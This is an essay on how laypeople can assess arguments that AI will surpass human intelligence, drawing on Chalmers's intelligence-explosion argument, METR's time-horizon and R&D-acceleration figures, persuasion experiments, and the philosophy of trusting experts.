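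A layperson can find that gap with simple arithmetic but can't fill it without knowing whether AI research slows down as the easy ideas run out. Even specialists disagree about that. In an old poll by Müller and Bostrom, the median estimate of the chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within thirty years was 90% among people at conferences on artificial general intelligence and 50% among the most-cited AI researchers.

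A layperson can also spot equivocation, which is using one word in two senses. If "more intelligent than any person" means scoring higher on tests of reasoning, the third premise doesn't follow from Good's reasoning, which requires a machine that is better at designing AI. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in a piece for IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers does define them in the published paper, but he assumes at first that there is a single scale of intelligence. He concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one.

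Chalmers offers a version of the argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence". It needs one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a second ability that we care about and that improves with the first. This version makes explicit a premise that the word "intelligence" had hidden, which is that the two abilities improve together. Better programmers might not be better biologists, and Chalmers calls the strength of such links an open question.

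News reports contain simpler cases. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had found that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling. A reader can find this error without knowing any computer science by asking what had doubled.

Laypeople can also look for missing premises. Grace (2022) gives several in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. One is that there is room for improvement above human level. No machine can beat a competent person at noughts and crosses, and AI may never predict the weather much further ahead than we can. Another is that an AI that outdoes one person would also outdo a society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. A proponent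 could reply that a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and Grace herself guesses that AI systems would share information better than people do. But this reply adds another premise, and the argument is weaker if nobody states that premise.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

For most of the argument's history there was no evidence about the loop. The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the old pace, with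 a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI is adding 80% to the old pace. If progress is only 1.1 times as fast, AI is adding 8%. A layperson can do this arithmetic but cannot tell which speedup is right. Someone who read only the summary of the AP (2026) story, which says "around twice as quickly", would not know about the lower figure.

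Outside experts can't check much more than laypeople can. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The public data support a weaker conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could show a single jump with no other change of pace, and that only the unreleased models rule this out. A layperson can check who had an interest in the result. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it had the right to disclose that there were redactions.

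Public figures about AI's share of the work are easier to find but also easier to misread. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa's analysis of the figure considers the case where other work is a strict bottleneck. If that work used to take half of engineers' time, even instant coding could only double what they get done.

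A doubled pace is also not enough to count as an intelligence explosion. Davidson takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Progress accelerated without faster growth in computing power, which counts against the strictest view, that the scarcest input sets the pace. A shortage of computing power could still slow research later, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Mowshowitz read the same report and wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. They disagree about the size of the returns, which Good's 1965 argument did not specify.

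### Extending a trend line

The argument from trends looks easier to check, because most of it is arithmetic. If METR's 27-hour time horizon keeps doubling every $d$ months, the horizon after $t$ months is

$$h(t) = 27 \times 2^{t/d}$$

The table shows where the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and the old one of seven lead.

| Time from November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
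|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 272 hours | 89 hours |
| 2 years | 2,743 hours | 291 hours |
| 3 years | 27,648 hours | 954 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 272 hours is nearly seven working weeks and 89 hours is a little over two. After three years, the faster trend reaches almost fourteen working years and the slower one about six months. So the choice of doubling time matters far more than the starting point, and published figures vary. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators*, a February 2026 essay from the think tank FAI, puts the doubling time at five to seven months. Newsroom America gives four months for METR's original plot.

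A reader can roughly check the claimed pace. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and 27 hours twenty months later. That is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach about 195 hours after another year. METR changed its tasks in between, so the check isn't conclusive, but it does show that the claimed pace is roughly right.

The 272-hour figure refers to tasks that a model completes half the time. If the success curve had the illustrative shape used earlier (with $\beta = 1$), the same model would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to 68 hours, and 99% only on tasks of less than three hours. A firm that needs work to be right nearly every time might therefore find the model useful only for short tasks, despite the headline figure of seven working weeks.

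The choice of tasks also matters. Epoch AI found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, which AI companies have deliberately targeted and where a computer can check the answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people posting the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. That conclusion follows only if office work resembles the tasks on the graph.

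There is some evidence against that premise. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google report about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if that ratio stayed fixed, real work would lag the benchmarks by only a year and a half at the current pace. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean the lag is growing too.

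The largest omission is any reason to expect the trend to last. Many processes that look exponential turn out to be S-curves, which level off at a ceiling, and the two are almost impossible to tell apart early on. In the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is still 90% as fast as it was at the start, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would have lengthened only to 4. ErnestScribbler found that different ways of analysing METR's data shift the doubling time by nearly that much. Yet anything at a tenth of its ceiling would reach it within a year if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, so a trend can be close to its end and show hardly any sign of slowing.

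Predicting when a trend will end has also gone badly. FAI describes a paper by University of Pennsylvania researchers that argued METR's trend was an S-curve about to flatten. On the day the paper came out, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend.

### Why compound growth feels wrong

A person who had watched the horizon go from 1 hour to 27 in twenty months might extend that pace in a straight line and expect about 16 more hours over the next year, for a total of 43. The exponential projection is six times as large.

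People tend to underestimate exponential growth, a mistake psychologists call exponential growth bias. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, asked people to extend rapidly growing series of numbers and graphs by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. The errors were larger when growth was faster, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of it improved the answers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, cite later research in which even highly educated people who knew about the bias showed it.

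Other experiments are more encouraging. During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that Americans tended to think of the virus's growth as linear, and that telling them to avoid this error raised their estimates. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases*, found that people did better when they heard doubling times instead of percentage growth rates. METR already reports doubling times. None of these experiments was about AI, and all tested people's intuition, whereas anyone with a calculator can avoid the bias.

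The bias is also easy to misuse in argument. FAI blames "exponential blindness" for people's repeated underestimates of AI, and gives the Pennsylvania paper as an example. But the researchers thought the growth would stop, which is different from failing to multiply and is sometimes correct. Exponential growth bias can explain why someone finds 272 hours hard to believe, but it isn't evidence that the horizon will reach that length.

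### Two cases for slower progress

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most thorough case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that an explosion would require self-improvement to stay fast for a long time, and that such an extraordinary claim needs very good evidence. He then gives reasons to expect a slowdown: good ideas get harder to find, the slowest part of any process eventually holds back the rest, and computing power and energy are limited. He also notes that enormous growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess.

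His evidence that ideas get harder to find includes economists' work on computer chips. Doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is a strong reason to expect diminishing returns, and a layperson can easily understand it. But chip density kept doubling for decades because the number of researchers grew. An 18-fold increase over forty-odd years is about 7% a year. In an intelligence explosion, AI would supply the extra researchers, perhaps much faster than that. The outcome depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than its difficulty, which we can't determine for AI from the history of chips.

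Whether progress in chess looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Every 400 rating points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in the odds. This is another instance of Chalmers's problem about rescaling.

METR's findings are more direct evidence about bottlenecks. They count against the idea that AI could not speed up research at all without more computing power, and METR saw nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. The findings provide little evidence about the much longer run of gains that Thorstad doubts. His demand for strong evidence still seems right for claims about superintelligence, but it is now too strict for the claim that AI can make AI research noticeably faster.

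In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also object to putting people and machines on a single scale of intelligence, partly because human ability has always included the tools people use. Grace similarly argues that an AI artist would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one using AI tools in late 2022.

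A layperson can see that the comparison with electricity concerns how quickly AI is adopted, not how capable it becomes. AI could surpass people in a laboratory years before hospitals or courts make much use of it. The objection bears on capability only if AI has to be widely used to improve. It might, because some skills may need feedback from real customers and patients. Inside an AI company, though, adoption is quick, and the doubled pace METR reported is hard to reconcile with decades of delay there.

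The 2026 evidence on judgement is more favourable to them. In METR's November tests, models did worse at open-ended work than at coding, and Kapoor told reporters that he was not surprised. Newsroom America explains why the weakness might persist. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of the recent progress, is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a direction for research. If AI research is limited mainly by that kind of judgement, the weakness would hold back the loop in which AI improves AI, unless models can learn such judgement from easier tasks, which nobody has shown either way.

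### Should you accept an argument you cannot refute?

A layperson who reads Chalmers and then Thorstad may be unable to refute either. Their conclusions conflict, so at least one of their arguments must be flawed. Failing to find a flaw in an argument is therefore not enough reason to believe it.

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), the philosopher Michael Huemer compares three ways to form a view on a controversial public question: believe the experts, suspend judgement, or weigh the arguments yourself. He argues that weighing the arguments yourself is usually the least reliable, because experts know more, have thought about the question for longer and are at least as clever. This favours believing experts when they agree and suspending judgement when they are split, as they are on the intelligence explosion.

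One reply is that choosing whom to believe also takes critical thinking. Another is that Huemer's comparison is about whole questions, while the individual steps of an argument differ in how much expertise they require. An expert is no better than a careful layperson at noticing that "twice as good" has replaced "twice as long", or at working out that 27 hours becomes 272. Suspending judgement is also harder for some people than for others. An official planning a school curriculum for the 2030s has to assume something about AI, and leaving the plan alone means assuming that not much will change.

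The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reached a conclusion close to Huemer's from experience. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019, first posted in 2013), he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and finding him convincing. He then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and the replies to the rebuttals too. He decided that in fields he didn't know, a skilled writer could persuade him of almost anything, so being persuaded was no evidence that a claim was true. Bayes' rule also implies that readers should keep their original opinion if false arguments sound convincing as often as true ones. If true arguments are twice as likely to sound convincing, someone who thought a claim was 10% likely should move only to 18% after reading a convincing argument for it.

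This is good advice about feeling persuaded, but it can protect a mistaken starting opinion. "Things will go on much as they are" is also a forecast. FAI notes that most people were dismissive of language models when ChatGPT came out in 2022, and anyone who has ignored every argument since then is badly out of date. Distrust also has to apply to both sides, so a reader who dismisses Chalmers's argument because clever arguments are easy to produce can't consistently accept Thorstad's because it sounds sensible.

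Giving each premise a probability is often better than accepting or rejecting the whole argument. Someone who gives each of Chalmers's three premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should put the conclusion at $0.8^3$, or 51%. The method is open to abuse, because a sceptic who splits the same argument into ten steps at 80% each will get 11%. But it shows which premise a person's doubt depends on. For most people that will be the third, and they can then ask specialists about diminishing returns instead of whether AI will take over the world.

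Arguments about AI also have an advantage over Velikovsky's, because some of them lead to predictions that can be tested soon. METR's time horizon should be around 272 hours by November 2027 if the recent pace holds, or around 89 hours if growth slows to the earlier pace. METR may struggle to build tasks long enough to show which figure is closer, but if it succeeds, readers will be able to compare the result with both predictions without any training in AI research.

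## Do laypeople tell strong arguments from weak ones?

Most people who hear an argument about AI come across it once, in a talk or an article, and never check its steps. Several researchers have tested how this affects people's views by asking for their opinion, giving them an argument or a headline about advanced AI, and then asking again.

Nearly all of these experiments measure views about AI's danger rather than its capability. Someone can believe that AI will far surpass people and still think extinction unlikely, so we can't infer much about belief in superhuman AI from the size of the shifts. The experiments are more useful for showing whether good arguments move people more than bad ones, how people react to objections, and how much the wording of a question affects their answers. These habits probably carry over to claims about capability, although fear may affect them.

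Being persuaded is different from judging well. If $\Delta$ is the average change in people's estimates after they read an argument, then a simple measure of judgement is

$$D = \Delta_{\text{strong}} - \Delta_{\text{weak}}$$

An audience that moves 10 points after both a sound argument and a flawed one has a $D$ of zero. An audience that moves 6 points after the sound argument and 1 point after the flawed one is less persuaded but has judged better. Most studies measure only how far people move and don't assess whether the argument justified the change.

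### Ten arguments and a decoy

In 2024 AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, wondered whether the arguments it found least convincing would also fail to convince the public. Its paper *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the resulting survey of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

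Ten of the eleven arguments were real. One of them was that people dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, that AI will have abilities superior to ours, and that AI will therefore dominate us. The eleventh was a decoy. It was introduced as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, but its content was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

When the eleven arguments were ranked by the change in people's estimates, the decoy came third from last. People also rated it the third most compelling, but that is a worse measure because the question was ambiguous. Someone could find the decoy a compelling argument about music.

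Those changes were small. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. If the people who changed their estimates had moved up or down at random, a gap that large would still appear about 7% of the time. Only about 45 people read each argument, so the order of adjacent arguments in the ranking is unreliable.

The full ranking is more encouraging. The authors thought the weakest real arguments were those about powerful black boxes, large impacts and competition among many agents. All three apparently ranked in the bottom four of the ten for raising people's estimates, which would happen by chance about one time in thirty. This is the survey's best evidence that laypeople respond to the quality of an argument. But this evidence depends on the authors having picked those three before seeing the results, and the standard of quality is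 two researchers' opinions.

The appeal to expert opinion ranked last, which surprised the authors because people often use it in public. The version on AI Impacts' list of arguments puts experts' typical estimate of the risk at about 0.4% to 5%, but people in the survey began with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. As one reader of the results pointed out, the experts' figure gave most of them a reason to lower their estimate. The argument's low ranking may therefore show that people used the evidence correctly.

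In the first round, each argument came with a short list of counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, often after calling the argument fairly compelling, and 7 raised them. Coin tosses would give a split this lopsided only about 1% of the time, so this result is less likely to be luck than the small rise in the main round. Estimates rose overall in later rounds, which left out the counterarguments, but people were not assigned to rounds at random.

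Some of the counterarguments had little substance. One of the ten arguments is that AI will change the world too quickly for people to stay in control, and a listed reply is that it is "not clear that advances in AI will produce very rapid changes". This denies a premise without giving a reason. Lowering an estimate can be sensible when an argument has obvious holes, but if replies like this can reverse an argument's effect, people may be responding to the mere existence of an objection. One reader suggested following each counterargument with a response, to see whether the estimates changed back.

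The answer format also affected people's estimates. People changed their estimates much more often, in both directions, with a slider than with buttons. Much of that movement was probably accidental, because a slider is hard to return to exactly the same place. People who used buttons gave much lower initial estimates, perhaps because options for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers look normal. The answer format could easily distort a poll about when AI will surpass people too.

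AI Impacts calls the survey "small and scrappy" and did no careful analysis or error checking. It could not make sense of some answers. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness, then cut their estimate of the danger from 26% to zero.

### An evening at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied people who heard a much fuller case. In March, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 of them filled in the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

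Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe rose by 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. How far people moved depended on how much they already knew about the arguments. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about them.)

| Familiarity beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
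| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern could come from good judgement or from newcomers believing whatever a fluent speaker tells them. Someone who has already considered an argument has little reason to change their view on hearing it again, while a newcomer should change theirs if the argument is good. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how the newcomers would have reacted to an equally fluent speaker with a bad argument, or with a good argument for the opposite conclusion, but the event had only one speaker.

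The experts' resistance is also hard to interpret. There were only ten experts, two of whom shifted their views, and they rated their own expertise. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, likewise found that short readings did not significantly shift the views of 111 AI experts. People who know a subject well may keep their views for good reasons or out of stubbornness.

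The audience's average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Newcomers' confidence rose most, by 0.8. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs and felt clearer about them. But an hour spent on a question that divides specialists could reasonably leave a careful listener less sure. Higher confidence is an improvement only if the new estimates are more accurate, and nobody can check that yet.

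These people had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title. Their starting median was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, though the Harvard version also asked people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some who answered both may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Soares, who was both the speaker and an author of the study, also has a stake in the result because he is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on this danger. The paper discloses most of these limits, but an independent team would have been better placed to run the study.

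### Headlines, essays and dates

People will also change their answers without hearing any argument. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, with hypotheses registered beforehand. Participants read five news headlines with opening passages about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, such as bias, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same.

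In two of the experiments, the headlines about existential threats led people to rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe, by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. On a ten-point version of the question, ratings rose by 0.31, which could be chance given the number of hypotheses tested. The question asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, the harm, so "capability" had a slightly different meaning here than in claims about superhuman AI. Because this wording might mix up likelihood and impact, Hoes and Gilardi added separate questions about each.

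The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, and found no consistent evidence that it does. In every group, people rated the immediate harms as more likely than the existential ones. So the headlines slightly shifted the belief they addressed without displacing people's other concerns. That is mildly reassuring, but the experiments can't show whether people weigh reasons, because the headlines contained hardly any.

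The extra reasoning in a full essay may not persuade people much more than a headline does. In 2016 Scott Alexander asked about three thousand readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read either one of four essays on the risks of AI or an unrelated one on whether we live in a simulation. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that concern rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale, about 6% of the scale's range. The headlines had also moved people by about 6% of the five-point scale, though the questions and the people were too different for a close comparison.

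Alexander's experiment is one of the few that also asked about capability. Readers' average rating of the likelihood of human-level AI before 2100 rose from 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10. Their average rating of the likelihood that such an AI would become superintelligent within a year rose from 4.8 to 5.2, while the rating for within thirty years stayed at 7.3.

The four essays were about equally persuasive, although one was only about a fifth as long as the others and several readers complained about how it was written. The essays stressed different steps of the argument, but Alexander found little evidence that readers changed their minds most about the steps their essay stressed. He suggests that readers who became more worried overall may have raised their ratings for every step. That would be poor judgement, since a good case for one premise is no reason to accept the others, but he thought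 the data were too noisy to tell whether this had happened. About two-thirds of the rise in concern remained a month later. Most of his readers already knew the subject well, so the general public might react differently.

Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a predicted date changes people's expectations. They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Some read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions by 2026, others read 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no date. The dates barely changed people's views on when jobs would disappear. Earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about job loss than later ones, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Only the 2060 date significantly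 raised worry on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable.

As of December 2026, AI has not replaced teachers and nurses, so people who dismissed the earliest predicted date were right to do so. But someone who ignores every prediction would also have dismissed that one, and the experiment can't show whether participants doubted an unsupported claim or refused to think about it.

Giving people more detail doesn't necessarily make them more concerned either. Travis M., in *Study Report*, describes an experiment from October 2025 in which 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 issues, including superintelligence. Half saw only one-sentence definitions. The others also saw longer descriptions, which for superintelligence meant imagining a billion coordinated AIs, each smarter than the smartest person. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 on a scale from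 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant. Three-quarters of the participants said they knew at least a moderate amount about AI, so many may have already heard the ideas in the longer description.

Campaigners run similar tests to decide which messages to use. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling of four messages about AI, fifteen times each. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. The researchers didn't ask whether the messages were true, so a false one could have done best.

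### When one side is wrong

Researchers have come closer to measuring $D$ on topics other than AI, where they can be fairly sure which side is wrong. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model argued for the theory with some people and against it with others.

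In the experiment with the standard model, arguments for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 11.9 points out of 100, and arguments against it lowered belief by 12.9. The difference could easily be due to chance. People rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than those against it, perhaps because they had picked theories they already found partly credible. How strong people find an argument is evidently a poor guide to whether its conclusion is true.

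In another experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguments against a conspiracy theory still lowered belief by 11.2 points, but arguments for it now raised belief by only 4.8. Part of that gap arose because the model sometimes started to argue for a conspiracy and ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. When the researchers compared only cases where the model would argue either side, arguments against the conspiracy still shifted belief by about 3 points more than arguments for it.

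Costello and colleagues cite earlier research, including a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter, as evidence that strong arguments move people more than weak ones. The two findings are compatible because an argument with invented evidence can still be logical, and a reader who can't check the evidence has no way to see what is wrong with it. Laypeople may therefore judge reasoning fairly well and still be easy to mislead about facts.

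Accurate facts can mislead people too. The truthful model's pro-conspiracy conversations still raised belief by 8.2 points in the quarter with the most accurate claims, because the model could choose suggestive facts and omit their context. Someone arguing about AI could do the same by listing this year's mathematical proofs and leaving out Epoch AI's office tasks.

People also seem to treat the amount of evidence as a sign of its quality. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how well AI models could change people's minds about political issues, in experiments with 76,977 British adults. Models instructed to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more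 persuasion. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

People are right to be more convinced by more evidence when the evidence is true. Political opinions mostly have no right answer, so the study can't show whether people ended up further from the truth. It does suggest that a speaker who lists twenty benchmark scores will convince more people that AI is about to surpass them, even if the scores are inaccurate or barely relevant.

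### What a better experiment would need

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that measures how well laypeople judge arguments that AI will surpass human intelligence. Researchers could create arguments of known quality for one by adding errors to sound arguments. For example, they could write one version of a text that uses METR's figures to project that the length of tasks AI can complete will grow tenfold in a year, and another that uses the same figures to conclude that AI will be ten times as intelligent. If both versions have the same length, tone and number of statistics, the error is the only important difference. Specialists who disagree about the future of AI should still be able to agree on which version contains the error.

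The experiment would also need a control, such as the decoy about music, to show how much people change their answers just because they were asked twice or want to be polite. The invented results below show why.

| Audience | Sound argument | Flawed argument | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges well | +8 | +2 | 0 |
| Believes any argument | +8 | +8 | 0 |
| Agrees with anything | +8 | +8 | +8 |
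| Ignores everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A study that used only the sound argument could not distinguish between the first three audiences. The Harvard study has the same problem, and people also disagree about whether its one argument was sound. Adding equally good arguments for the opposite conclusion would show whether people simply prefer one side.

Finally, the researchers would need to compare people's answers with what later happens, because the quality of an argument doesn't determine whether its conclusion is true. They could ask for the probability that METR's time horizon will pass 200 hours by November 2027, along with dozens of other questions that will be settled within a year or two. On average, people who judge arguments well should make better forecasts after reading the sound ones than people who read the decoy.

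Such an experiment would have to be much larger than AI Impacts' survey, which had 45 readers per argument. Suppose people changed their estimates about as often as they did in that survey, and the net share who raised them was 10 percentage points higher for a strong argument than for a weak one. The researchers would need about 550 readers per argument to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hoes and Gilardi recruited enough people to test nearly twenty arguments on that scale.

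## Can a layperson work out which experts to believe?

People who can't judge the arguments about AI can try to judge the people who make them. A juror does this when two engineers disagree about why a bridge collapsed. The juror can't redo the calculations but may notice that one engineer works for the builder.

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) set the terms of the modern debate about this difficulty, which philosophers call the novice/expert problem. A chemist can test another chemist's knowledge by asking about something she already knows, but a novice doesn't know enough about the subject to do this. Goldman asked whether a novice could still have good reason to believe one expert over another, and discussed five kinds of evidence: how the experts argue, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

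### Debates and credentials

Novices can rarely check an expert's premises, but they can watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never answers any, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether the answers are right. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give those too.

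Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks a strong performance in debate is easy to fake, and that a well-prepared debater will beat any real expert who lacks the same skill. Grundmann, in *Experts*, also doubts that success in debate is worth much as evidence. It is especially unhelpful for judging claims about superhuman AI, because each side answers the other's points. When sceptics argue that good ideas are getting harder to find, proponents reply that AI will supply more researchers, and sceptics then ask where the computing power will come from. A debate can expose someone who knows nothing about the subject, but it won't help a layperson choose between two people who both know it well.

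Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts, since examiners award a doctorate when they judge that the student has mastered the field. Credentials are useful for choosing a dentist, but they help less with this question because the most highly credentialed AI researchers disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have said since 2023 that AI may surpass people within about twenty years. LeCun has long argued that language models won't reach human-level intelligence without a different design.

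An award also shows what someone knew when they did the work that earned it. Grundmann gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that HIV causes AIDS. And the question of whether AI will surpass people draws on several kinds of expertise, which no single degree covers.

### When do more experts count for more?

If ten experts expect superhuman AI by 2035 and three don't, it seems natural to side with the ten. Goldman's reply is that extra experts add weight only if their judgements are at least partly independent. Let $H$ be the claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the first and second expert's belief in it. The strength of their joint testimony is

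$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The first fraction on the right is what the first expert contributes, and the second is what the other expert adds. Suppose the first expert is right 80% of the time, whether such claims are true or false. That makes the first fraction 0.8/0.2, or 4. Someone who began at 50% should move to 80% after hearing from this expert. The effect of the second expert depends on how they reached their view. (The numbers are invented.)

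| Second expert | Second fraction | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Equally reliable, reached the view separately | 0.8/0.2 = 4 | 94% |
| Checks the first expert's reasoning and catches some errors | 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 | 86% |
| Agrees 80% of the time, whether the first is right or wrong | 0.8/0.8 = 1 | 80% |
| Always agrees | 1/1 = 1 | 80% |

The last two rows show Goldman's main point. If a guru's thousand followers believe whatever the guru says, their agreement gives an outsider no more reason to believe the guru. The same is true of followers who sometimes disagree, if they are as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right.

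The philosopher David Coady criticised this argument in 2006 and 2012, as Alves and Posselt discuss in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. He denied that dependent opinions are always worthless, and gave a qualified defence of believing the view that more experts hold. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* presents a related objection by Jennifer Lackey, using an example of students in a logic exam. If Chad copies Beth's answer blindly, he adds no evidence, but if he first satisfied himself that Beth is good at logic, his copying is evidence that she is. Similarly, a reporter who has covered AI for ten years and always repeats one researcher's forecasts adds no new evidence about AI, but her choice of researcher is some evidence that the researcher is reliable.

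This is a fair but limited correction to Goldman. The reporter's choice of researcher is only one piece of evidence, no matter how many forecasts she repeats, and it is weak evidence if she chose the researcher because everyone else had.

Barnett defends the idea of dependence by basing it on what an outsider could have predicted. In his example, Dawn judges the sex of chicks by their head movements, while millions of other people judge it by their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says a chick is female and the millions say it is male, an outsider should put the odds at 50–50. Once one person has used the strut method, everyone else who uses it is certain to agree, even though nobody has copied anyone else.

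Much of the agreement about AI may be like this. Thousands of people who extend METR's time-horizon trend will reach similar dates, and if METR's tasks are a poor guide to other work, they will all be wrong. The same goes for sceptics who all rely on the history of electricity. A layperson can ask experts what their forecasts are based on, and count the separate kinds of evidence instead of the people. But some dependence is hard for an outsider to see. Levy points out that scientists constantly have to rely on one another, and that it takes knowledge of a field to tell healthy reliance from herd behaviour.

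Grundmann is more optimistic. He thinks laypeople can identify experts in two steps. They first treat working scientists as experts in at least a minimal sense, then follow the consensus among the scientists in the relevant field. The first step relies on science selecting its members through training, open competition and criticism. Laypeople should withdraw their trust if they learn that a field has stopped working this way.

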